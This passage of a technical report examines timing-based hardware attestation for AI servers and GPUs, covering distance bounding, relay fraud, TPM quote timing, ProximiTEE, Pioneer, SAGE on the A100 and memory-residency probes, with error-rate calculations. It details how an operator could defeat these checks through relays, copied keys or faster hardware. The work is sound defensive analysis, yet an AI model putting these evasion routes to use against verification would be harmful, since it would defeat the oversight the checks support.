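The protocol has no final signature that would reveal invented challenges, so the attacker can safely send them to the card in advance. The table uses the first four bits of the rows in Hancke and Kuhn's example, but the attacker's guesses are made up for illustration.

| Round | Row 0 | Row 1 | Attacker's early guess | Real challenge | Correct answer | Attacker's answer |
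|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, obtained from the card |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, a wrong guess |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, a lucky guess |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, obtained from the card |

In half the rounds the attacker guesses the challenge correctly and already has the right answer. In the other half the card has destroyed the bit he needs, and he guesses that bit with an even chance. His chance per round is therefore

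$\dfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \dfrac{1}{2} \times \dfrac{1}{2} = \dfrac{3}{4}$

The risk, $(3/4)^n$, first falls below one in a million at 49 rounds. The attacker must also be prevented from running the card twice with the same nonce, or he would learn both rows. Hancke and Kuhn prevent this by limiting the card's clock speed or by having the card add its own nonce.

A noisy connection requires many more rounds, because the Verifier has to tolerate some wrong bits. Slides by Hancke and Kuhn (2006) give an example in which a tenth of the bits arrive wrong and the rates of false acceptance and false rejection must each be kept to 1 in 10,000. Brands and Chaum's protocol then needs 70 rounds, and Hancke and Kuhn's needs 360. Hancke and Kuhn's would still finish sooner on a common type of card, in 0.11 ms rather than 1.34 ms, because it sends no long messages over the card's slow ordinary channel.

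### Distance, mafia and terrorist fraud

Researchers distinguish three ways to cheat such a protocol. In distance fraud, a dishonest prover acts alone and pretends to be nearer than it is. Mafia fraud is an ordinary relay attack, in which the distant prover is honest. In terrorist fraud, the distant prover is dishonest and helps an accomplice near the Verifier, but gives the accomplice nothing useful for a later attack. Stajano, Wong and Christianson give the example of a sympathetic citizen who helps a terrorist at a border by supplying the right answers to the immigration officer.

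If B's security chip keeps its key secret and follows the protocol, an operator who owns both servers can only pass messages to and from the chip. The chip is then an honest prover, so the attack is mafia fraud rather than terrorist fraud, even though the operator owns the chip.

The operator can commit distance or terrorist fraud if he controls how the distant device handles the timed exchange. To commit terrorist fraud in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, he could read both rows out of B after the slow preparation and send them to A, which would then answer every challenge immediately and correctly without having B's key. To commit distance fraud, he could have B send its answers early. The two rows agree in about half the rounds, so B would be right three quarters of the time, the same rate that Avoine and colleagues give for mafia fraud.

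Hancke and Kuhn assume that the prover has no accomplice closer to the Verifier, and Brands and Chaum's protocol doesn't stop a prover who has one. Later protocols partly resist this attack, called terrorist fraud, but they offer little protection here because the definition assumes that the prover doesn't want to give the accomplice a lasting advantage. An operator has no reason to keep a key from his own second machine. Running the timed exchange inside hardware that he can't read or alter protects better, but if he has already copied the key, no time limit will reveal that he did.

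### Why attestation hardware is a poor fit

In 2008, Parno judged distance bounding infeasible for TPMs because they took half a second or more to compute a signature. Light can circle the Earth about four times while an average TPM computes a signature.

A relay must fit between the attacker's fastest signing time and the deadline, so slow signatures would not matter if they always took the same time. But Parno also reported that signing times vary considerably, both within one TPM and between brands. If signatures took between 500 and 550 ms, the slack would be 50 ms, enough for a relay partner 7,500 km away.

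Brands and Chaum's solution was to sign after the timed exchange. A TPM's owner can't add such an exchange, because the chip offers only a fixed set of commands. Puddu gives this as the main reason distance bounding works for SGX but not for TPMs. SGX runs ordinary programs, so the two sides can agree on a key first and then time a very simple operation.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues found in 2020 that security hardware had become faster, but that signing times still varied too much for a time limit to rule out relays. The strictest distance-bounding protocols tolerate timing errors of only a few nanoseconds, and each nanosecond of error changes the measured distance by 15 cm. These protocols also need a radio with a precise clock, wired directly to the security chip, which ordinary computers don't have.

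Coarser limits may still be useful. In *simTPM*, Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel (2019) put a TPM on a phone's SIM card. Because anyone can move a SIM card to another phone, they suggest distance bounding as one way to tie the TPM to the phone. Two research groups have measured how well a coarse limit works for ordinary computers.

### Timing a series of TPM quotes

In *Catching the Cuckoo*, Fink, Sherman and colleagues (2011) set out to protect people who use public kiosks, such as cash machines or voting terminals. In their scenario, an attacker removes the real kiosk and installs an impostor that forwards challenges to it. The user knows the real kiosk's public key, but checking the signature doesn't expose the impostor because the real kiosk signs the responses. The user carries a smart card that runs a timing test.

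1. The card sends a nonce, and the TPM signs a reading of its internal clock.
2. The card requests a series of quotes, each with a fresh nonce.
3. The TPM signs another clock reading.
4. The card checks the signatures and compares the total time with times recorded earlier on a kiosk in a safe setting. It then releases one of two passphrases, which shows the user whether the kiosk passed.

Repeating the quotes helps because a relay adds its delay every time, whereas random variations partly cancel out.

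Fink and colleagues timed runs of 200 quotes on a Dell desktop. A run took about 149 seconds, or 0.74 seconds per quote. They timed the smart cards separately, combined the variations and found a standard deviation of 0.50 ms for the whole run. They set the limit 0.82 ms above the expected time. If the variation is purely random, 95 per cent of honest runs should meet that limit.

Fink and colleagues calculated that an attacker would have to move 1.5 megabytes within those 0.82 ms, which requires a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second. No wireless technology of the time was that fast, so the attacker would have needed a cable, which an inspector could look for. AI data centres now have much faster links, but the slack formula also gives a limit on distance, which they did not calculate. Divided among 200 quotes, 0.82 ms leaves 4.1 µs for each, enough for a round trip to a relay partner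 about 410 m away over fibre or 610 m away in a vacuum.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Fink and colleagues never connected the card to the TPM for a complete test, and they never ran a relay. They also calculated the variation from only the largest cluster of results. In their TPM summary, 351 runs fell into that cluster and 45 into another about 4 ms later, far beyond the limit. More than a tenth of honest runs would therefore have failed, on top of the expected 5 per cent. They considered false alarms likely and left the rate for later work.

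The attacker's hardware is a bigger problem. The limit allows 0.82 ms on a run of 149 seconds, or about 5.5 parts in a million. An attacker who has the real kiosk could replace its operating system with a leaner one. If this saved 1 ms per quote, he could relay over 100 km of fibre and still finish on time. He also has the TPM that measures the time, and the test works only if he can't interfere with its clock.

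### ProximiTEE

Dhar and colleagues avoided timing signatures. Their ProximiTEE system uses a trusted device called ProximiKey, which plugs into the server's USB port. Puddu's thesis describes the procedure.

1. The Verifier opens an encrypted connection to ProximiKey, whose certified public key it already knows.
2. Software on the server starts the SGX enclave. ProximiKey attests the enclave in the ordinary way and opens an encrypted connection to it.
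3. ProximiKey sends the enclave a random number $r$ over this connection. The enclave returns $r + 1$, and ProximiKey checks and times the answer.
4. They repeat this 50 times. The enclave passes if at least 15 correct answers arrive within 186 µs.
5. The Verifier then communicates with the enclave through ProximiKey.

If the server's software relayed the attestation to an enclave elsewhere, only that enclave would have the key needed to read $r$, so every challenge would have to travel there and back.

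The prototype used an inexpensive USB 3.0 development board and about 3,800 lines of software. The researchers tested it on three computers over 20 million rounds of honest checks and simulated attacks. To favour the simulated attacker, they put the relay partner at the other end of a 1 m network cable, with all its answers ready in advance. They also kept both computers' network queues full, which had cut the round trip from 380 to 153 µs in a separate test. They then halved the measured network delays to represent an attacker with an infinitely fast network card.

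| | Average time | Range containing 95 per cent of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on the local server | 185 µs | 150–200 µs |
| Enclave behind the relay | 264 µs | 209–650 µs |

With the chosen limits, an honest server fails the initial check about once in 43 million attempts, and a relay passes with probability $3.55 \times 10^{-34}$. These results imply that about two thirds of honest answers meet the 186 µs limit, compared with roughly 1 in 1,100 relayed answers. The relay probability is too small to observe in an experiment, so it is calculated by combining the rates for single rounds, which is valid only if delays in different rounds are independent. Delays on a real network often come in bursts, so the true probability could be much larger and still be negligible.

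The result against relays over the internet is convincing, because even well-connected data centres in the same region are usually a millisecond or more apart. A relay to the next rack is harder to detect. Puddu notes that InfiniBand, a fast connection common in AI clusters, can have a delay as low as 7 µs, which is less than the 10 to 20 µs variation in the prototype's USB timing. A device in one of the server's PCIe slots would do better, because it could respond in as little as 1 µs.

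After the initial check, ProximiKey keeps sending about 83 challenges a second. One answer that takes 205 µs or longer suspends the connection, and two in the recent window end it. Puddu puts the chance of wrongly ending an honest connection over ten years at $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$. But he calculates this by squaring the chance that a single honest answer is too late, so the figure appears to describe only one pair of answers, and ten years would include about 26 billion answers. The calculation also implies that 1.3 per cent of honest answers are too late, a rate that would wrongly end a connection within minutes. The continuous check therefore needs either a looser rule or better evidence that honest answers are rarely late.

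Puddu's analysis leaves out an operator with physical custody, who could unplug ProximiKey and move it to server B, where every answer would be on time. The operator could also replace the server's USB and network hardware with something faster. If this removed all of the usual delay, the 186 µs limit would allow a relay partner up to 28 km away. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that a trusted device in an untrusted place may not stay intact. If a regulator used ProximiKey to check a suspect operator, tamper-evident seals would have to attach it to both the server and the building.

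Because timing can't detect a copied attestation key, the researchers added a second method. An administrator starts the server once from ProximiKey, which loads a minimal operating system with no network access. This system starts a genuine enclave and gives it a secret that only the same enclave on the same processor can recover. That enclave later attests other enclaves on the machine. The method requires the server's built-in start-up firmware to be trustworthy, which is again hard to guarantee if the owner is the suspect.

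### Choosing a limit from measured times

A Verifier should first time honest servers under all the conditions they will face, including full load, then build the fastest relay it can and time that too. Suppose a Verifier attaches a timer to server 17 and records 10,000 honest answers, of which 9,500 arrive within a limit of 50 µs. It then sets up a relay to a server 1 km away, and 2,000 of 10,000 relayed answers also meet the limit.

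With a single round, an honest server would fail 5 per cent of the time and the relay would pass 20 per cent of the time. Repeating the round improves both figures if the Verifier accepts some late answers. For $n$ rounds, of which at least $k$ must be on time, the two error rates are

$P(\text{false alarm}) = \displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i}$

$P(\text{missed relay}) = \displaystyle\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$

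where $q = 0.95$ is the share of honest answers that arrive on time and $p = 0.2$ is the share of relayed ones.

| Answers that must be on time | False alarm | Missed relay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
| 20 of 20 | 64 per cent | 1 in 95 trillion |
| 14 of 20 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 540,000 |
| 12 of 20 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 9,800 |

Requiring all 20 answers would reject most honest servers. Requiring only 14 would cause about 19 false alarms a year with hourly checks on 64 servers, out of roughly 560,000 checks. The Verifier could repeat a failed check before raising the alarm. If the two results were independent, honest servers would almost never fail both, and the relay's chance of passing would only double, to about 1 in 270,000. They may not be, because a server that is overloaded now will probably be overloaded a second later. Waiting longer before the second check would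 reduce this problem but also give the operator time to put the declared server back in place.

The missed-relay figure applies only to the relay that the Verifier tested. If the operator has better network equipment and half of his answers arrive on time, he passes the 14-of-20 rule about once in 17 attempts. He would be unlikely to pass every hourly check for a day, but he might pass a single check at enrolment.

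The slack formula limits how far away a relay partner can be, whatever network equipment the operator uses. If the operator's fastest device needs at least 20 µs to produce an answer, a 50 µs deadline leaves 30 µs of slack. A relay partner more than 4.5 km away then can't answer a single round in time, except by guessing. Within 4.5 km, the Verifier has to rely on its measurements and should repeat them whenever faster equipment comes on the market.

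## Timing a checksum to prove what code a processor runs

The timing checks described so far depend on a secret key inside the device, so an attacker who has copied that key can answer from any computer. Software-based attestation needs no key. The Verifier sends a random number, called a seed, and the device uses it to compute a checksum, a short number that depends on the contents of its memory. The checksum code already runs as fast as the processor allows, so the extra instructions an attacker needs to hide altered memory make the answer late.

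### A small delay repeated millions of times

The checksum code is a loop. In each round, it uses the current checksum to choose a place in memory, reads the word stored there and mixes that word into the checksum.

Suppose a tiny device has eight words of memory, numbered 0 to 7, containing 4, 9, 2, 7, 1, 8, 3 and 6. Each round adds the chosen word to the checksum, multiplies the result by 3 and keeps the last two digits:

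$C_{new} = 3\,(C + M[C \bmod 8]) \bmod 100$

The Verifier sends the seed 10. Malware has changed word 4 from 1 to 5.

| Round | Clean device: word read | Clean device: new checksum | Altered device: word read | Altered device: new checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word 2, containing 2 | 36 | Word 2, containing 2 | 36 |
| 2 | Word 4, containing 1 | 11 | Word 4, containing 5 | 23 |
| 3 | Word 3, containing 7 | 54 | Word 7, containing 6 | 87 |

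The Verifier has a copy of the correct memory, does the same calculation and expects 54. The malware could store word 4's original value, 1, somewhere else and use it whenever the loop reads word 4. But the order of the reads depends on the seed, so the malware has to check whether each read is of word 4, which takes extra time in every round.

SWATT applied this method to small embedded devices in 2004. A year later, *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) brought it to an ordinary PC with a 2.8 GHz Intel processor. The cheapest attack the researchers considered added two instructions to the loop, at a cost of 0.6 processor cycles per round, or about 0.2 nanoseconds. If an attack costs $o$ cycles per round and the processor runs at $c$ cycles per second, $n$ rounds add a delay of $no/c$. This delay has to exceed $a$, the most time the attacker could save in other ways, so

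$n > \dfrac{ca}{o}$

Seshadri and colleagues set $a$ to 0.2516 ms, almost all of which allows for an attacker who eliminates the network delay. With that value, the formula requires about 1.17 million rounds. They used 2.5 million to allow for variation in the network, and with that many rounds the attack adds 0.54 ms to a run of about 49 ms.

In tests at two places on a local network, honest and altered code ran alternately for two hours at each place. Every altered run missed the deadline. At one place, 5 of the 60 honest runs also missed it. The researchers thought a better estimate of the network delay would prevent these false alarms.

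### Why the device must have no outside help

The checksum contains no secret, so any computer with a copy of the correct memory can compute it. The altered server A from the earlier example could forward the seed to server B and return B's answer. Seshadri and colleagues call this kind of relay a proxy attack. If B's processor needs 5 per cent less time for a 49 ms task, it saves about 2.4 ms, enough for the seed and answer to travel over fibre between servers 240 km apart.

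Pioneer excludes the proxy attack by assuming that the device can communicate only with the Verifier while the check runs. Seshadri and colleagues suggest connecting the two with a cable, if the device has no other network connection, or configuring the local network's switches to deliver all the device's packets to the Verifier.

They also assume that the Verifier knows the exact processor model, clock speed and memory delay, that nobody has overclocked the processor or altered the hardware, and that the machine has only one processor. The checksum code also has to be the fastest possible, because an attacker with faster code could use the time saved to cheat. They could not prove this for Pioneer. In some places they could add a no-op instruction without slowing the loop, so an attacker could do some work there without adding to the running time.

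### Attacks on the checksum, and a proof of speed

In *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software* (2004), Shankar, Chew and Tygar defeated Genuinity, an earlier scheme that relied on side effects of computation that are slow to simulate. They argued that such schemes were unlikely to succeed without trusted hardware. Genuinity's designers disputed the criticism in a published reply.

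Later attacks exploited details that the designers had overlooked. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009), in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, built malware out of fragments of legitimate code and compressed legitimate code to make room for malware. They ran their attacks, including one on SWATT, on ordinary wireless sensors, and argued that the schemes would be difficult to repair. Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, in *Conqueror*, report that researchers defeated Pioneer by making the processor's address tables for instructions and for data map the same address to different memory, so that the processor ran altered code while the checksum read a clean copy.

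Two of the researchers behind the 2009 attacks later worked on a design that used a small amount of trusted hardware. In the paper on that design, El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) objected that software-only methods lacked concrete security guarantees.

The best answer to that objection is a checksum with a proof that nobody can compute it faster. Gligor and Woo published one in 2019. Their checksum is the value of a polynomial at a random point $x$, with the words in memory as its coefficients. For the words 3, 5 and 2 and $x = 4$, the value is $3 + 5 \times 4 + 2 \times 4^2 = 55$. Horner's rule computes this with only two multiplications, as $(2 \times 4 + 5) \times 4 + 3$. Gligor and Woo proved that, in a detailed model of a processor, any program that uses the least possible time and memory must use Horner's rule.

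*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) implements this on a small ARM computer. Its program goes through 192 KB of fast memory 500 times in about 10 seconds. It combines each word with a value derived from the seed, so malware can't skip memory full of zeros. To survive, malware has to keep swapping itself with the original contents, using slower memory outside the checked area. The test detected single-instruction malware with almost no misses and few false alarms.

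The proof limits what software on that computer can do in a given time, but it does not limit another computer, and the memory contents are public. A machine that needs 1 per cent less time would save 100 ms on a 10-second run, enough to relay across 10,000 km of fibre. Doku and Dinda therefore still need a trusted timer on a secure cable, a fixed clock speed and unaltered hardware.

### SAGE

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) applies the timed checksum to NVIDIA's A100, a GPU with no confidential-computing hardware. It runs the timer in an SGX enclave on the server's main processor. A remote customer attests the enclave in the usual way, and the enclave then checks the GPU.

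Ivanov and colleagues assume a remote attacker who controls all the software on the server, including the operating system and hypervisor. He can change commands on their way to the GPU and run his own programs there. They trust SGX and the hardware and firmware of both processors. They exclude physical attacks on the processor, side channels in SGX and undocumented features of the GPU. The last exclusion is a large one, because Gu and colleagues later found unexplained registers on the H100.

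The check also gives the enclave and the GPU a shared key, using the Diffie–Hellman exchange described earlier. In the steps below, $H$ is a hash function.

1. The enclave chooses a secret number $a$ and computes $v_0 = g^a$, $v_1 = H(v_0)$ and $v_2 = H(v_1)$. It sends $v_2$ to the GPU as the seed and starts the clock.
2. The GPU computes the checksum $c$, chooses a random number $r$, and computes $w_0 = H(c\,|\,r)$, $w_1 = H(w_0)$ and $w_2 = H(w_1)$. It returns $w_2$ with an authentication code that requires knowledge of $c$.
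3. The enclave stops the clock and checks the time and the code.
4. The GPU chooses a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b$, with an authentication code made from $w_0$. The two sides reveal the earlier values in their chains, and each checks that the other's values hash to what it received before.
5. Both sides compute the key $g^{ab}$. From then on, the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with this key.

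The checksum $c$ acts as a secret that has to last only through step 3. By then $w_2$ has fixed $w_0$, so an attacker who works out $c$ later is too late to substitute his own key. The exchange has been verified with Tamarin, but the model assumes that nobody else can compute $c$ in time, and therefore that the attacker has no other suitable GPU.

### Leaving the A100 no spare time

An A100 has 108 multiprocessors, and malware could use any that the checksum left idle. SAGE runs 2,048 threads on each multiprocessor, 221,184 in all, and gives each thread 32 registers, the GPU's fastest storage. The threads use every register, so malware that needs one has to use shared memory, which takes 30 cycles to reach rather than 4.

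Reading the GPU's main memory is much slower, at 250 to 500 cycles. A multiprocessor hides this wait by switching among groups of threads. It can hold $A = 64$ groups and run $S = 4$ of them at once. If each group does $X$ cycles of useful work and waits for $Y$ cycles, the other groups can fill the whole wait as long as

$Y \le X\left(\dfrac{A}{S} - 1\right) = 15X$

A wait of 250 cycles therefore needs at least 17 cycles of useful work. SAGE does this work by shifting and adding numbers in the registers during the read.

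Writing such tightly packed code was difficult because NVIDIA publishes little about the A100's native instructions. The team worked out the instruction format by decoding existing programs. The team's hand-built checksum ran about 230 per cent faster than a version produced by NVIDIA's assembler.

The checksum also has to show that the GPU is running the same copy of the code that it is checking. Otherwise malware could run an altered copy and compute the checksum over a clean one. SAGE addresses this with self-modifying code. In each round, the program writes part of the current checksum into one of its own instructions, so a GPU running a different copy gets the wrong result.

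However, the GPU keeps recently used instructions in a cache, and the A100 has no command to clear it. The program can make the GPU fetch the changed instruction only by filling the 128 KB cache with other instructions. This lengthened the loop from 428 instructions to 8,342, and a quarter of the GPU's capacity went unused while it waited for instructions.

### The measured margin

The researchers timed four versions of the checksum.

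| Version | Time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time for an Intel processor to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checksum | 0.4941 s | 99 per cent | 102 s |
| The same with one added instruction | 0.4977 s | 98 per cent | 102 s |
| With self-modifying code | 0.1309 s | 75 per cent | 47 s |
| With self-modifying code and an inner loop | 12.40 s | 100 per cent | 2,337 s |

Over 100 runs, the plain checksum had a standard deviation of 0.9 ms. The deadline was 0.4964 s, 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With one extra instruction, the shortest reported time was 0.4966 s, which missed the deadline.

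The margin is only 0.2 ms, and although the check caught all 100 altered runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Repeating the check with new seeds would reduce that risk. Ivanov and colleagues put the false alarm rate at about 0.5 per cent. At that rate, hourly checks on the 512 GPUs in the 64-server example would produce about 61 false alarms a day, each requiring another run. The long verification time matters less, because the Verifier can choose a seed and compute the expected checksum in advance.

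A bigger weakness is that the measured margin is for the plain checksum, which doesn't protect against malware that runs one copy of the code and checks another. The version with that protection leaves a quarter of the GPU idle, and Ivanov and colleagues concede that its long loop makes added instructions harder to detect. The inner loop uses the idle capacity, but verification then takes 39 minutes on the Intel machine. No version combines full protection with a practical verification time. The researchers think NVIDIA could fix this by adding an instruction that clears the cache.

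They also estimate a 0.85 per cent chance that 2.5 million random reads all miss a particular word of memory, and call this negligible. That chance would be too high for a security check, but the estimate seems to cover only one thread's reads. With 221,184 threads reading different places, the real chance should be far smaller.

### Other GPUs, nearby and far away

SAGE's enclave reaches the GPU over PCIe, with a delay of about 500 nanoseconds. Pioneer had to allow 0.25 ms for its local network, 500 times as long. Network jitter therefore has almost no effect on SAGE's timing, but the GPU's running time still varies by far more than the PCIe delay. The deadline is 2.3 ms after the average honest response, and an attacker can use that slack for a relay.

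The table applies the slack formula to SAGE's plain checksum. The last row assumes that two A100s can split the threads, which seems possible because the threads work independently and the GPU only adds up their results at the end.

| Hardware that computes the answer | Time needed | Slack | Greatest distance over fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 | 494 ms | 2.3 ms | 230 km |
| A GPU that needs 10 per cent less time | 445 ms | 52 ms | 5,200 km |
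| Two A100s sharing the work | 247 ms | 249 ms | 24,900 km |

No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so distance would not stop an operator with two spare A100s.

Ivanov and colleagues propose making the run shorter than a message's round trip to a remote GPU. This helps against relays but makes tampering harder to detect. With 1,000 rounds instead of 100,000, the run would take 4.9 ms, and two A100s sharing it would save only 2.5 ms. But one added instruction would lengthen the run by only 36 µs. To detect it as reliably as before, the Verifier would need the standard deviation to fall from 0.9 ms to 9 µs, and the published measurements don't show whether it would.

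Other GPUs in the same server are harder to rule out as helpers because they are so close. SAGE checks the GPUs one after another, starting with the most powerful, and keeps each one under its control while it checks the next. In a preprint of the paper, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) argued that an attacker gains no speed from other GPUs if they are all identical. That holds when one GPU replaces another, but two GPUs sharing the work can be faster than one. In a server with eight A100s, seven are still unchecked when the first run begins, so they could share its work. Challenging all eight at once, with different seeds, would keep them all busy.

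### What the customer learns from the enclave

The customer never times the GPU directly, so the result is only as trustworthy as the enclave's attestation. If server A relays the request to an enclave in server B, that enclave will check B's clean A100 and truthfully report success. The customer can detect this by comparing the processor's chip ID with the one recorded for server A. An operator who has extracted a signing key could forge the report without any enclave timing the GPU.

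The enclave's clock is also a concern because the operating system, which SAGE treats as hostile, decides when the enclave runs. If the operating system could pause the enclave after it sends the seed but before it starts the clock, the GPU would get extra time.

SAGE's protection of data after the check also has an apparent gap. The preprint treated the GPU driver, the software that controls the GPU, as trusted, but the published version does not list it among the trusted parts. Yet SAGE relies on NVIDIA's programming interface to keep other software out of the memory that holds the customer's data. An attacker who has replaced the driver does not need that interface, and under the paper's threat model he can reach GPU memory directly.

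### SAGE since 2023

SAGE appears to have remained a prototype for the A100. Nobody seems to have published a version for the H100 or Blackwell, or a working attack on the original. Ivanov and colleagues expected SAGE to work on Volta and Turing, two older NVIDIA designs, with small changes. A newer design would need new measurements and probably new code, because the fastest checksum depends on the chip's details.

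Recent research on GPU attestation has taken other approaches. *WarpGuard* (2026) describes SAGE as the closest earlier work on GPUs, but notes that it doesn't connect the GPU's attestation with that of the program on the main processor. *WarpGuard* instead records the path a program takes as it runs and has a remote Verifier examine the record. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* uses timing but sets no deadline for a fresh answer. Its certificates contain a summary of past measurements that a Verifier can check without access to a GPU.

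NVIDIA's built-in attestation has removed much of the need for SAGE on newer GPUs. Ivanov and colleagues recommend using both, arguing that the result is sound as long as one of them is secure. But the two can fail together on an Intel server, where both depend on the processor's attestation key. An operator who extracted that key, as Chuang and colleagues did, could defeat both.

### When to accept a timed checksum

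A timed checksum is most useful against an operator who may have copied a signing key, since the check doesn't use one. A reviewer using it for that purpose should insist on the following conditions.

- The Verifier knows the exact GPU model and clock speed, and the operator cannot change either during the check.
- Independent experts have tried to write a faster checksum and failed. On SAGE's figures, code that is 1 per cent faster saves 4.9 ms, more than the 3.6 ms that one added instruction costs.
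- No other processor can help. An inspector has disconnected the server from every network, and the Verifier challenges all its GPUs simultaneously.
- The timer is a separate device that the Verifier controls, connected directly to the server. An enclave in the suspect's own processor is not enough.
- The measured margin comes from the version in use, including its self-modifying code, and from the fastest attacks that the reviewers could build.
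- The checksum code starts the approved program itself, and that program keeps the whole GPU busy, so that malware has no opportunity to take over between the check and the work.

An inspector at server 17 could meet most of these conditions on an A100, though someone would still have to make the self-modifying code practical. A regulator checking the same server over the internet could not, because nobody would be there to disconnect the cables or guard the timer. Even a successful check on site would not show which A100 had produced the checksum, since every A100 produces the same one from the same seed and memory contents, so the inspector would also have to compare the card's serial number with the record.

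## Timing a memory challenge on an AI accelerator

SAGE's timed checksum works only if no other processor can help. A Verifier can reduce the number of processors that could help by setting work that only a large AI accelerator can finish in time. Monfared and colleagues built four such challenges, which they call probes, for a Verifier who trusts neither the server nor the GPU's firmware, so none relies on a key stored in the hardware.

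| Probe | What the answer time reflects | Cost to an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Spare capacity for parallel hashing | Constant power use, some memory, slower AI work |
| Sequential delay | Spare capacity in the general-purpose cores | Constant power use, some memory, slower AI work |
| Matrix multiplication | Spare capacity in the tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic | Constant heavy use of those cores, and some memory |
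| Memory residency | Whether given data sits in the GPU's own memory | Little power or speed, but most of the memory |

### Three probes that measure how busy a GPU is

In the proof-of-work probe, the Verifier sends a random value and the GPU searches for an input $x$ whose hash $H(x)$ falls below a target. The GPU can only search by trial and error, which it does across thousands of threads. If one input in 8,000 works, the search takes 8,000 tries on average, while the Verifier confirms the answer with a single hash. The hash function, Argon2id, uses a lot of memory, 1 MB per thread in these tests, so that chips built only for hashing gain little advantage.

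Luck makes the search times vary enormously. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation is as large as its average, so one slow answer means nothing. The Verifier therefore averages many rounds and accepts if

$\bar{T} \le \dfrac{1}{\lambda_{min}}$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average time per round and $\lambda_{min}$ is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. The average of $n$ times has a relative standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. To notice a 10 per cent slowdown at two standard deviations, the Verifier needs about 400 puzzles.

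Monfared and colleagues ran this probe on NVIDIA's T4, a small GPU for running models, while a language model ran on the same chip. TinyLlama, which used about 2 GB of memory, slowed the answers moderately, and Qwen2.5-7B, which used about 9 GB, slowed them more.

The sequential-delay probe uses a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps have to happen one after another. The GPU squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus, and repeats. If it starts with 2 and the modulus is 77, the first four results are 4, 16, 25 and 9. Each result depends on the one before it, so extra processors don't make a chain finish sooner. The real numbers are far larger, and the GPU returns a proof that lets the Verifier check the result quickly. On the T4, running 256 chains side by side gave much steadier times than proof of work, and the times grew almost in proportion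 to the number of squarings.

The matrix-multiplication probe targets tensor cores, the units that carry out over 90 per cent of the arithmetic in large language models. The H100 test used square matrices with 32,768 rows, so one multiplication took about 70 trillion operations. To check that $AB = C$ without repeating the multiplication, the Verifier uses Freivalds' algorithm, which picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Five such comparisons need about 2,200 times less arithmetic than the multiplication. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

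All three probes are poor at detecting relays. Suppose a proof-of-work puzzle takes one second on average, and server A forwards it to an idle GPU in server B, 300 km away. The relay adds 3 ms, or 0.3 per cent, and the Verifier would need about 440,000 puzzles to detect it. Sequential delay times vary less, but a good CPU core can usually finish a single chain sooner than a GPU core can. Monfared and colleagues rate both sequential delay and matrix multiplication as only moderately hard to outsource.

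### The memory residency test

The fourth probe depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in the same package as an AI accelerator's processor. Data in HBM reaches the processor far sooner than data stored anywhere else.

1. The Verifier fills a large part of the GPU's HBM with random data, which the operator cannot compress.
2. It waits for a random time, between 0 and 120 seconds in the tests.
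3. It sends a batch of fresh nonces. The network card writes them directly into the GPU's memory, without going through the main processor.
4. The GPU runs many copies of Argon2id at once, mixing the nonces and the stored data into the hashes. Each read depends on the result of the one before, so the GPU cannot fetch the data in advance.
5. The GPU hashes all the results into a single digest and returns it.
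6. The Verifier checks the digest and the time, then picks a new waiting time.

Monfared and colleagues tested an H100 with 60 GB of challenge data. Across 550 measurements, answers took over 350 ms longer when the data was in the server's main memory than when it was in HBM. Reading through the data beforehand made the answers faster, but the response times for the two locations remained clearly separate. When they also loaded Qwen2.5-72B, a model too large for the GPU's memory, part of the challenge data spilled into main memory and the answers came late.

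They set no formal thresholds and report no rates of false alarms or missed cheating. A few hundred measurements are too few to estimate those rates precisely. Even if all 550 measurements had been of honest answers and none had been late, the true false alarm rate could still be about 0.5 per cent. With one challenge a minute on average, that would mean about 7 false alarms a day for each GPU, or 3,700 a day for the 512 GPUs in the 64-server example.

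The test uses hardly any extra power, and the researchers found a negligible loss of speed in the models they ran alongside it. But it occupies 60 GB, three quarters of an H100's memory. An honest operator who needs the whole GPU for a large model would either fail the test or shrink the model to fit the remaining 20 GB. The test therefore better suits GPUs that are supposed to be idle or lightly used, where it limits what else the operator can run.

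### How long 60 GB takes to arrive

An operator who wants that memory back could store the challenge data elsewhere and fetch it when a challenge arrives. The fetch time depends on the route. NVIDIA gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB/s, its NVLink connection to other GPUs as 900 GB/s and its PCIe connection as 128 GB/s. The last two figures count both directions, so only half of each is available for incoming data. MEGWARE's *NVIDIA DGX H100 Datasheet* lists ten network ports on a server with eight H100s, each carrying 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second in each direction.

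| Where the data is | Bandwidth towards the GPU | Time for 60 GB |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own HBM | 3,350 GB/s | 18 ms |
| Another GPU, over NVLink | 450 GB/s | 133 ms |
| The server's main memory, over PCIe | 64 GB/s | 938 ms |
| Another server, over one network port | 50 GB/s | 1,200 ms |

These are the shortest possible times for moving all the data once. Using all ten ports together would cut the last figure to 120 ms at best. Fetching the data from any of these places is therefore easy to detect if the challenge reads all of it.

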